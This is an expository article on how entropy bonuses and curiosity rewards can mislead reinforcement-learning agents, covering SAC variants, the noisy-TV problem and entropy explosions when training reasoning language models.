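One remedy is to subtract the running average of entropy rewards from each new one. Yu and colleagues call this version SACZero. In the chain, a step that earns 0.14 when the average is also 0.14 now earns nothing, so only the 0.05 penalty remains and the agent has a reason to finish. The agent still earns a bonus in states with above-average entropy and receives a penalty in those with below-average entropy.

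The other remedy, SACLite, removes entropy from the critic altogether but keeps it as a loss term in the actor's update. In the corridor with ten dead buttons at one end, a SACLite agent would have no reason to go to the buttons, but a SACZero agent might, because their room offers more entropy than average.

Both versions solved the chain and did better than SAC on the ordinary walking task. On a harder walking task with pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACLite also beat SACZero. Yu and colleagues then compared all three methods on a wider set of tasks, with β tuned automatically.

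| Tasks | Can an episode end early? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | No | SAC was much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up |
| Two walkers, a lunar lander and a racing car | Yes | SACLite did well throughout; SAC depended more on the starting β |
| Four simulated running and hopping robots | In three of the four | The three methods were nearly equal |
| Eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite | No | SACLite was much better on three and about the same on five |
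| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | SAC learned more slowly on some and still broke the limit at the end of training on others |

Reward inflation cannot explain all of these results, because many of the tasks cannot end early. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the average entropy reward changes as β falls, so the critic has to keep revising its estimates. Centring removes this problem, which fits with SACZero doing about as well as SACLite on the box-pushing and safety tasks. The other is that the entropy reward can be higher in some states than in others for reasons unrelated to the task. Centring leaves those differences in place, which fits with SACZero doing no better than SAC on the DeepMind tasks.

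Ending an episode early does not always cause trouble either. SAC did as well as SACLite on the running and hopping robots, even though they can fall over. This is likely because those robots earn their reward by staying up and moving, so a reward for long episodes encourages roughly the same behavior as the task.

Lowering the starting β from 1 to 0.1 was not a reliable fix. It helped SAC on the ordinary walker and the lunar lander but hurt SACLite on the harder walker and SACZero on the racing car. The latter two tasks seem to need a lot of randomness early on. With SACLite, the designer can supply that randomness without also rewarding the agent for long episodes.

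Yu and colleagues claim that the entropy reward has a hidden drawback in practice, though they say explicitly that they are not arguing against maximum-entropy learning, the general approach of maximising reward and entropy together. They recommend leaving the entropy reward out of the critic, or centring it when it is needed. They also found that most of the benefits people credit to maximum-entropy learning came from the loss term, but they offer no theory of why.

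### When precision matters

An entropy reward can mislead an agent even when all episodes have the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step problem in which actions again run from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

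An ordinary agent should go to the good state and act precisely. With β = 1, however, the best achievable totals for the second step, reward plus entropy, are

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 = 1 − 1.61 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 = −1 + 0.69 = −0.31

The agent can safely use only a tenth of the action range in the good state, but all of it in the bad state, where its actions don't matter. Entropy is therefore ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher in the bad state, while reward is 2 lower, so the bad state scores higher whenever β exceeds about 0.87.

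In practice, SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good one. SAC's result was more extreme than the exact optimum for β = 1, which would still go to the good state 43 per cent of the time. SAC's policy was a single bell curve, which cannot easily split its probability between two halves of the range, and it settled in the middle of the bad half.

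Centring the entropy reward would not help here, because both routes take two steps and subtracting the same amount from each step leaves the gap unchanged. Removing entropy from the critic, as SACLite does, would help because the values of the two routes would then depend only on the task reward. With β still at 1, the same calculation for SACLite shows the agent going to the good state 88 per cent of the time.

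Zhang and colleagues also prove that a trap like this can be added to any decision problem with continuous actions. One can insert intermediate states at any state, each with some actions that lead back to the original problem and others that lead to a dead end. The dead end's reward and the share of actions leading to it set the intermediate state's combined value, and so determine where a maximum-entropy agent will go. The best policy for the task reward alone doesn't change, but the best policy for reward plus entropy can become as bad as any policy in the original problem. The proof shows that such traps can exist for any fixed β above zero, but not that they are common. In any given problem, a small enough β makes them harmless.

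### Cars, quadrotors and a robot cat

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control problems, using five random seeds, to see whether something similar happens in realistic tasks. They gave SAC a fixed β of 0.2 and PPO no entropy bonus. SAC did worse on three problems: steering a car along a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling Opencat, a small four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly when the quadrotor physics was simplified so that the controller set only thrust and pitch. Automatic tuning of β helped on some of the three hard tasks, but SAC still did not beat PPO.

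The explanation is similar to the one for the two-step problem. When the car is about to leave the path, only a narrow range of steering and braking will bring it back. Once it is far off course, most actions are about equally bad, so the policy can act randomly and collect more entropy while losing little reward. The critic therefore overvalues states where the agent has already failed.

PPO differs from SAC in many ways besides entropy, so its better scores do not show that entropy is the cause. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a second critic on the same data as SAC's, with no entropy in its target. As the car was leaving the path, this critic gave the highest values to a small region of actions that steered the car back. SAC's own critic rated a different region highest, and the car drifted further away. The agent's experience already contained the information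 it needed, so a lack of exploration cannot explain this mistake.

They then let the algorithm switch between the critics. The actor learned from the critic without entropy in states where the two ranked actions very differently, and from the usual critic where they broadly agreed. The actor's loss kept its entropy term in both cases, so this method, SAC-AdaEnt, is close to using SACLite only in states where the entropy reward would mislead the agent. The table shows average scores with standard deviations, and higher is better.

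| Method | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, β = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, tuned β | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest. The car's average also improved, but its runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Tuning β made the quadrotor worse, possibly because a single coefficient has to serve both states that need precision and states that don't. The switching method is only a diagnostic, since comparing the critics across all possible actions is impractical with many action dimensions.

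SAC beat PPO on the other three tasks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion. In one, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Moving straight towards the wall brings an immediate reward, and PPO settled there as its policy became less random. SAC's critic gave higher values to the ends of the wall, and its agent got past. In Hopper, SAC leaned the one-legged robot forward, which led to faster hopping later, although the critic without entropy rated this pose below a more stable one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether the distortion helps depends on the task, and they do not reject maximum-entropy learning for control in general.

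### Randomness as protection against surprises

Another reason to accept some loss of precision is that a policy that has practised many ways of doing a task may cope better when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target and then put an obstacle in the way. A standard agent, which had learned one route, almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

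They also prove that maximum-entropy training raises a guaranteed minimum on how well the policy does when an adversary changes the environment within certain limits. The guarantee covers larger changes when the policy has more entropy. Their experiments support this. When they moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the largest β could handle big displacements. In a peg-insertion task, SAC and the standard agent both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. Only SAC coped with shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.

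A maximum-entropy policy doesn't have to be equally random everywhere, which answers part of the objection about precision. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine's agent acted precisely while passing penalized areas and more randomly once it was clear of them. Adding the same amount of noise to every action of a standard agent could also get it around a new obstacle, but it then strayed into the penalized areas. SAC can learn to be precise where it matters if mistakes reduce reward enough relative to β. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step problem, mistakes didn't reduce reward enough, because the agent could avoid the risk by going to a state where precision was useless.

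The guarantee protects a given reward against changes in the environment only if the designer trains on a different, more pessimistic one. That reward includes the logarithm of the original and a term for how unpredictable the environment's response is, which could itself draw an agent towards random transitions. Eysenbach and Levine note that this term is hard to compute unless the environment is equally unpredictable everywhere. They also stress that robustness requires a relatively large β, but a large β kept SAC from finishing the chain.

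Robustness may not require an entropy reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* credits entropy for the performance of a real four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours and then managed slopes, wooden blocks and stairs, but that demonstration included no comparison without entropy. Yu and colleagues compared SAC with SACLite, which keeps the entropy term in the loss but drops the entropy reward, on a navigation task modelled on Eysenbach and Levine's. They added an L-shaped obstacle only after training. Over 500 test episodes, SAC averaged 9.46 points and SACLite averaged 9.68, where a perfect run without the obstacle scores about 10.3. On this task, the loss term alone gave as much protection as the loss term and the reward together, though the difference is too small to show that SACLite is more robust.

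## The noisy television: randomness found in the world compared with randomness the agent makes

An entropy bonus depends only on how the agent chooses its actions, whereas a curiosity reward is larger when the result of an action surprises the agent. This can encourage exploration, since new things usually surprise a learner more than familiar ones, but it can also keep the agent watching a source of random noise that it can't predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It resembles the gaming of an entropy bonus, but the randomness comes from the world rather than from the agent's own choices, so the two failures mostly need different fixes.

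### Rewarding prediction error

A curious agent trains a second network alongside its policy. This predictor guesses the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as the predictor's surprise:

−ln p(next observation | current observation, action)

In practice, the reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features of the observation. When the agent keeps returning to one part of the world, the predictor improves there and the reward falls, which encourages the agent to move on. This can work well without any other reward. Agents that never saw the game score scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers often put new sights where a player makes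 progress.

A reward for prediction error does not shrink to zero when the outcome is random. Suppose a coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the predictor has seen. If the reward is −ln p instead, it stays at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With this second reward, even a perfect predictor leaves an average reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions.

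Prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce. Error can also persist when the world isn't random, if the predictor is too simple or lacks information it needs.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. Their agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. PPO never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

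They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a fifth action, which changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, but in some of the runs that lasted long enough, the agent eventually reached the goal consistently.

The slowdown affected both versions of curiosity tested. One learns features that capture the parts of an observation the agent's actions influence, which should filter out a television that flickers by itself. This filter fails when the agent has a remote control, because the screen then responds to its actions.

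### Random network distillation

Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed the predictor's target. The method adds a second network, with random weights that never change, and trains the predictor to reproduce that network's output for the observation the agent has just received. The correct output is now a fixed function of the observation, so the predictor can learn it. A coin toss produces only two pictures, and the reward fades once the predictor matches the fixed network on both, even though the next toss is still unpredictable. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

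Random network distillation still rewards unfamiliar pictures, so an agent loses interest in a television with 30 channels once it has seen them all, but not in one that keeps showing new images. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents using random network distillation explored well without this action but got stuck watching the photographs when it was available.

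*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same failure in a world where half of the cells are noisy. The method failed when it received the television's pixels but not when it received only the agent's state. With only the state, the agent still spent only about 53 per cent of its time late in training in the predictable half, because a state's novelty doesn't depend on whether there is anything to learn there.

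### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the original prediction problem and try to remove the irreducible part of the error. Their network predicts the next observation and also the variance σ² that it expects around that prediction. The reward is

(actual − predicted)² − ησ²

averaged over the parts of the observation, where η sets how much to subtract. For the coin, a well-trained network predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, so the reward is zero when η = 1. In the Mario and Space Invaders tests they set η to 2, which would turn the same coin into a penalty of 0.25. The training loss rises with the predicted variance unless the errors are large enough to justify it, so the network can't simply treat everything as noise.

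In one experiment, a television in a grid of rooms filled about half of the agent's view with random numbers whenever the agent chose one otherwise useless action. An agent with the ordinary curiosity reward visited far fewer states than it did without the television, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. The noise-subtracting agent also did much better than the other methods in the two video games with the photographs.

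They found a natural noisy television in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives around mazes robbing banks. Leaving a maze and coming back moves the banks to random places, and the player can drop dynamite whose explosions are hard to predict. An agent trained only on curiosity kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared on top of its car, but it covered much less of the maze. Subtracting the noise made the agent cover more of the maze and score less, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

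The method depends on the variance estimate, which is not guaranteed to contain only irreducible noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the estimate becomes less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where exploration depends on it most.

### Newer results

Another approach is to reward improvement in the predictor. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, estimate the logarithm of the predictor's error before its latest update and reward the decrease from that estimate to the current value. The error on a coin toss stops decreasing, so the average reward goes to zero. They tested the method on a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers when the control's value was above zero. The table gives the share of the state space that each agent visited, over five random seeds.

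| Reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the predictor | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 |

Rewarding improvement lost the least coverage. However, its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version was small compared with the spread between runs, and it explored less when there was no noise. Noise subtraction did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

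A theoretical result from this month suggests that better training alone will not solve the noisy-television problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with buttons, a display of digits and random colours, and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses either to inspect the machine or to play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off from then on. Playing lets the agent keep operating the display with the buttons, but never tells it in advance whether the alarm will ring.

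The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn by watching. Yet each new colour is a fair coin toss, which gives one bit (0.69 nats) of surprise even when the agent knows the exact odds. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising surprise always chooses to play, whatever its discount factor. An agent rewarded for how much its actions can influence later observations does the same, because the buttons control the digits. Playing is the exact optimum for both agents, so more training would only make them more certain to play.

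They also find that some rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs can favour policies that gather less evidence than they could. Rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, avoids this when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each one a nonzero probability.

### Measuring both kinds of randomness

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to put the two failures on one scale. They treat policy entropy as a proxy for variety in the states an agent visits, and they split the entropy of the next state into two parts:

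next-state entropy = randomness of the world + effect of the agent's choice

The randomness of the world is the entropy that remains once we know the action. It equals the average surprise that a perfect predictor leaves. The effect of the agent's choice is the mutual information between action and next state, meaning how much the next state reveals about which action the agent took. Policy entropy splits in a similar way:

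policy entropy = effect of the agent's choice + choices that leave no trace

The table applies this to four simple cases, in nats. Each television has 30 equally likely channels.

| What the agent does | Policy entropy | Randomness of the world | Effect of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses ten dead buttons at random | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches a television that changes by itself | 0 | 3.40 | 0 |
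| Presses the remote control at every step | 0 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Steps left or right on a coin toss | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

An entropy bonus depends only on policy entropy, and the part of a curiosity reward that never fades depends only on the randomness of the world. Neither measures how much the agent's choices change what happens. An agent that always presses the noisy television's remote control keeps earning curiosity reward, even though its actions are completely predictable and its policy entropy is therefore zero.

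### How the two failures differ

An agent can exploit a noisy television only if the environment contains one and the agent finds it and learns that watching it is rewarding. Policy entropy can be raised immediately in any state, because the algorithm already knows the policy's probabilities and can calculate how to change them before the agent tries anything. A designer can remove a television from a simulator, but cannot remove the policy's own randomness in the same way. In a fully deterministic world, a curious agent with a good enough predictor has no unpredictable observations left to seek, but an agent with an entropy bonus can still earn it by choosing randomly among buttons that do nothing.

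The two rewards also have different limits. With a reward of −ln p, the limit for a television depends on what the screen can show. Thirty channels give up to 3.4 nats per step, and pure static on a screen of 84 by 84 black or white pixels gives about 4,900. The entropy of a policy with the maze's five actions can't exceed ln 5, or 1.6 nats, whatever is on the screen. The entropy of a Gaussian policy has no such limit. The weights on the two rewards matter too, but when the agent has few actions, a screen full of static can give a far larger reward than the entropy bonus.

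Most of a curiosity reward fades as the predictor improves, leaving only the error caused by randomness in the world. An entropy bonus does not depend on what the agent has already tried, so it falls only if β falls or the policy becomes less random.

The two failures look different during training. With a noisy television, the agent stays in one place or repeats one action, and the prediction error there remains high, while its policy entropy may be low. When an agent games an entropy bonus, its policy entropy is high, which is what a designer worried about entropy collapse hopes to see, so the designer needs another measurement to detect the problem.

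### Where the comparison gets closer

These differences are clearest for an entropy loss term, but an entropy reward can draw the agent to particular places, as a television does. The corridor described earlier has one dead button on the left and ten on the right. If a noisy television is added to the left-hand room, an agent with a curiosity reward goes left, while one with an entropy reward still goes right.

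For the agent with the entropy reward, the right-hand room is much like a television in that it has to exist, the agent has to reach it, and the reward there doesn't fade. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the attraction more favourably, as leading the agent to states where high entropy coincides with high return. But SAC chose the bad state in Zhang and colleagues' two-step problem, which shows that the return doesn't have to be high. Zhang and colleagues stress that this bias remains after training has converged, as Viteri and colleagues also found for curiosity.

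But the room with ten dead buttons is completely predictable, so a curious agent would soon have no reason to stay. The entropy reward attracts the agent to places where its choices don't matter, whether or not anything random happens there. This attraction is also limited. With K actions, a state where all of them are equally good is worth at most β ln K more per visit than one where only one action is safe. For five actions and β = 0.01, that limit is 0.016.

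A television with a remote control also blurs the distinction, because the agent causes the noise. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. Still, the agent decides only when the channel changes, and the television supplies the random picture. The agent collects the most surprise by pressing the button at every step. An entropy bonus would discourage this, since a policy that chooses evenly among the maze's five actions presses the button only once every five steps on average.

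An entropy bonus can also lead an agent to keep triggering noise that the bonus does not reward. In the valley test, a policy that chose the extra control uniformly between −1 and 1 would freeze the car about half the time.

The alarm machine shows the difference between the two rewards most clearly. The same three actions are available in both modes, so the agent can collect the same future entropy whether it inspects or plays. An agent trained only on an entropy reward would choose evenly among the three actions at the start, so it would inspect the machine a third of the time. The agent that maximises surprise never inspects it. In this case, the entropy agent learns more because it ignores the display, while the surprise agent is drawn to it.

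### Which repairs carry over

Most fixes for curiosity don't help with an entropy bonus. Subtracting predictable noise would remove the whole bonus, because the algorithm can compute the policy's randomness exactly. Rewarding improvement in a predictor would replace the bonus with a different reward. SACLite's fix for the entropy bonus, removing entropy from the critic, has no good equivalent for curiosity, because a curious agent needs to plan its way to unfamiliar places.

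One repair partly carries over, because the two rewards share the problem that made the walking robot stay in the splits. Any reward that is positive at every step favours long episodes. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, ran into this problem with an agent that seeks out errors in its own estimates of future reward. They train the agent to maximise the largest single error in an episode instead of the total. A route with ten errors of 0.1 then counts for less than one with a single error of 0.5, although the ten errors add up to twice as much. On a simulated moon landing, the agent did worse without this change, though they note that the version that maximised the total may have needed different settings.

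The same change would remove an agent's reason to prolong an episode for entropy. But the agent would then earn a bonus for randomness at only one step, which is much less than an entropy reward is supposed to do. It also wouldn't solve the noisy-TV problem. This agent isn't distracted by noise that has no effect on reward, but noise in the reward itself can still trap it. Griesbach and D'Eramo removed the random terrain from the moon landing for a related reason.

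Baram and colleagues address the randomness an agent makes itself by rewarding only the effect of the agent's choice. The agent then gets no reward for choosing randomly among ten buttons that do nothing. They tested this in a grid of four rooms where several actions all moved the agent right, away from a goal in the top left corner. With seven such actions and one each for left, up and down, a maximum-entropy policy would move right 70 per cent of the time. Treating the seven copies as a single action removes that bias.

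Rewarding the full entropy of the next state would recreate the noisy television problem, because that entropy includes the world's own randomness. Baram and colleagues exclude this randomness, partly because it is undesirable when the aim is control and partly because it is hard to estimate. Viteri and colleagues examine a reward that adds next-state entropy to policy entropy. In a small example where one action at the start reveals a hidden fact about the world, the best policies that depend only on the current state take that action only one time in three.

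Which actions are removed as redundant also depends on what counts as a state. In text generation, the state is the text so far, so every token leads to a different next state and none is redundant. A model that picks tokens at random would still earn the full bonus.

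## Language models that dissolve into noise

Adding an ordinary entropy bonus to the loss in reinforcement learning can make a working language model pick tokens almost at random within a few dozen training steps, even when the bonus's coefficient does not look large. One model stopped writing readable text at a coefficient of β = 0.005, half the value that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel treated as usual for Atari games.

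### An explosion at step 40

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) set the entropy coefficient slightly too high to see what an entropy explosion does to a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 questions, and the algorithm updated the weights 16 times on that batch. A full run lasted 714 steps.

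Entropy did not explode with β = 0.001, but with β = 0.005 it exploded at step 40, after the model had trained on only about 5,000 questions.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the original model and the step-40 model the same question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For the first token of the answer, the original model put nearly all its probability on a few sensible openings. The step-40 model's distribution was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and many of its top-ranked tokens were meaningless.

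The rest of the answer differed just as much. The original model wrote coherent steps, with low entropy at most positions. The few high-entropy positions were often words such as "To", "Once" and "Then", which set the direction of the reasoning. The exploded model had high entropy at almost every position, and its output was a string of unrelated tokens. Examples from the following year's competition looked the same.

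The first token is the most informative part of this comparison because only the question comes before it. Earlier nonsense in the answer cannot explain the flat distribution there, so training must have flattened it. The evidence comes from one run and a handful of questions, but the change is too large for that to matter much.

Hu and colleagues show a collapse at β = 0.05 in which entropy rose to its upper bound, about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of this size. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the coefficient in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. According to Jiang and colleagues, that work found that small coefficients brought little improvement and large ones caused entropy to explode rapidly. Shen cites the same work as finding that changing the coefficient did not change accuracy on some mathematics tasks.

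### One coefficient, two datasets

The French company Mistral ran into this problem while building its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (Rastogi et al., 2025) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters on two datasets, using the same entropy coefficient for both. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only mathematics problems, but exploded when it contained both mathematics and programming problems.

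They list the bonus among the approaches that did not work for them, because its effect depended so much on the dataset. They report entropy for these runs but not the coefficient or any test scores. The comparison still shows that the same coefficient can be too weak to stop entropy falling in one run and strong enough to cause an explosion in another, so a designer cannot assume that a coefficient that is safe on one dataset will be safe on another.

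### How noise takes over

At most positions in an answer, only a few tokens make sense, and a trained model gives the others almost no probability. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, a sensible alternative has 0.1, and the remaining 150,000 tokens have practically none. The entropy is then 0.325 nats. Moving one percentage point of probability from the most likely token to the alternative raises the entropy by 0.021 nats. Spreading that percentage point evenly over the 150,000 useless tokens instead raises it by 0.174 nats, about eight times as much.

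Splitting probability between two sensible tokens also yields less entropy in the long run. It can produce at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while spreading probability over the whole vocabulary can produce up to 11.9. An objective that rewards entropy over the full vocabulary therefore gives most of its reward for moving probability onto the tokens least likely to be useful.

Spreading probability this way can be worthwhile in a small action space. If an agent neglects eight of a game's ten actions, sharing one percentage point among the eight gives each a 1 in 800 chance, and the agent will soon try them all. A language model that shares the same percentage point among 150,000 tokens gives each a 1 in 15 million chance. A good token that the model has neglected will still almost never appear in a sample, so the model learns nothing about it. Instead, the model samples nonsense more often.

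As the earlier hand calculation suggested, this spreading starts slowly. If no reward opposes the bonus, each update raises the probability of the useless tokens by an amount roughly proportional to the square of their current probability. They gain about 70 times as much per update when their probability is 10 per cent as when it is 1 per cent, so entropy could rise suddenly. In a real network, shared weights could make the change faster or slower.

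Each token then becomes part of the context for the next one. After a stray token, the model must continue a text unlike those it learned from, and its predictions are likely to be less certain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this causes a "chain reaction", in which uncertainty at one position creates more uncertainty later, but they do not test this explanation separately. Huang and colleagues write that one error in a chain of reasoning can invalidate everything after it, whereas a robot or an agent in a grid can often recover from one bad action.

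### When no reward opposes the bonus

Training on correct answers normally pushes entropy down, but GRPO and its variants get this push only from groups with mixed results. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that all eight of its attempts fail is (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 43% |
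| 1% | 92% |

When all eight attempts at a question fail, the update for that question consists only of the entropy bonus. The added noise makes correct answers even rarer, which removes more of the reward signal.

The entropy bonus also acts unopposed on questions that the model always answers correctly, but the damage there is self-limiting. Once the added noise makes some answers wrong, the group is mixed again and the reward counteracts the bonus. Because all questions share one network, those that still produce mixed groups can also limit the noise on harder ones. Entropy is likely to explode when too few questions produce mixed groups.

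This might help explain the difference between Mistral's two datasets. A program earned the correctness reward only if it passed every test, and *Magistral* notes that this often left all the answers in a group with the same reward. Mistral's training method removes such groups before each update, and in a separate experiment, giving partial credit for passing some of the tests cut the discarded data to a third. But if the 3-billion-parameter runs also used this filter, the bonus never acted on a group without a reward signal, and the explosion needs another explanation. Correct programs may still have been too rare, or programming may have left the model less certain at more positions. The entropy curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

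The tail of useless tokens may not be the whole cause either. Jiang and colleagues tested a bonus that covered only the likely tokens, and only at uncertain positions. Entropy still rose far too high at β = 0.0001 unless they set a target level for it. This may be because the set of likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens.

### Longer answers tolerate less

If small leaks of probability add up over an answer, a coefficient that is safe for short answers should become harmful for long ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on answer length and comparing each run with one that had no bonus. The two tasks were Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

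On Countdown with a limit of 32 tokens, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 both improved accuracy, while 0.01 lowered it by 30 percentage points. With a limit of 512 tokens, even 0.0001 no longer helped, and 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.1 per cent without a bonus to practically zero.

The same trend appeared on MATH over longer answers. The two smaller coefficients helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens. At limits of 4,096 tokens and above, every coefficient tested made the results worse.

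The Countdown results roughly match the formula for summed entropies, which puts the threshold near 0.003 for 32 tokens and near 0.0002 for 512. On MATH, a coefficient of 0.001 still helped, even though it is well above the threshold for 512 tokens. The formula may put the threshold too low there, because many answers are shorter than the limit and a model can correct some mistakes.

A higher length limit gives a model more room to work as well as more chances to make an error. With 32 tokens it must answer almost immediately, while with 512 it can try several combinations first. Without a bonus, accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the share of invalid tokens, so the experiment cannot show that accumulated errors alone caused the decline with the bonus. It does show that a coefficient tuned on short answers can fail on long ones,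 which matters because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

### What the theory adds

Shen provides a theory of both the benefit and the drawback of the bonus. Without a bonus, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the answer. The bonus is supposed to keep entropy from collapsing, because the gradient would then vanish and learning would stop, whether or not the policy was good.

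The next question is how far a policy can be from the best one when learning has almost stopped. Let ε be the size of the gradient that remains. Without a bonus, Shen proves that

lost reward ≤ ε / C

where C is larger when the policy gives more probability to a fully correct answer. With a bonus, where ε is now the gradient of the reward and bonus together, the limit becomes

lost reward ≤ ε² / (2βC′) + βT ln(V/m)

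Here C′ plays a similar role to C, T is the length of the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and m is the average number of acceptable tokens at each position. (Strictly, m is the T-th root of the number of correct answers.)

The first part of the sum is the benefit. When ε is small, ε² is much smaller, so the same small gradient can guarantee a better policy. The second part is the harm, which doesn't shrink with more training. It grows with the length of the answer, the size of the vocabulary and the scarcity of correct answers.

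In a game with 100 steps and ten actions at each step, only one of them right, a policy that always chooses the right action gives up 100 × ln 10 × β, or about 230β, in entropy bonus compared with random play. In the earlier 1,000-token example, the figure is about 10,920β, or 47 times as much. The greater length accounts for a factor of ten. The larger vocabulary, even after allowing for the extra acceptable tokens, accounts for a factor of less than five because it enters through a logarithm.

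The theory gives an upper limit on the lost reward, and the actual loss can be far smaller. One of Shen's experiments used β = 0.002, for which the limit is about 22 in the 1,000-token example, even though the whole reward is only 1. Yet the model trained with this bonus did slightly better than the one without it. The theory also treats every token's score in every context as a separate number. A designer could use it to understand what makes a bonus dangerous, but not to choose β.

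### Is any fixed coefficient safe?

Hu and colleagues argue that tuning cannot remove the sensitivity to β, because it comes from long answers and large vocabularies. Several runs with small coefficients suggest that a fixed coefficient can still be stable for a language model. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, and Shen's is an average over six.

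| Source | Model | Task | β | With bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 0.001 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.001 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | Mathematics | 0.001 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 0.001 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.001 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
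| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 0.001 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.001 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 0.002 | 45.2 | 45.0 |

None of these models ended up producing noise, and no difference is much larger than one percentage point. Repeating the training could easily reverse the smaller differences. Huang and colleagues also trained both their models to write helpful replies, which a separate model scored. The bonus lowered those scores very slightly.

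A small bonus can be harmless because it has little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter run with β = 0.001, Jiang and colleagues found that entropy fell early in training much as it did without a bonus. Entropy did not explode, but the bonus also failed to prevent the collapse it was meant to stop.

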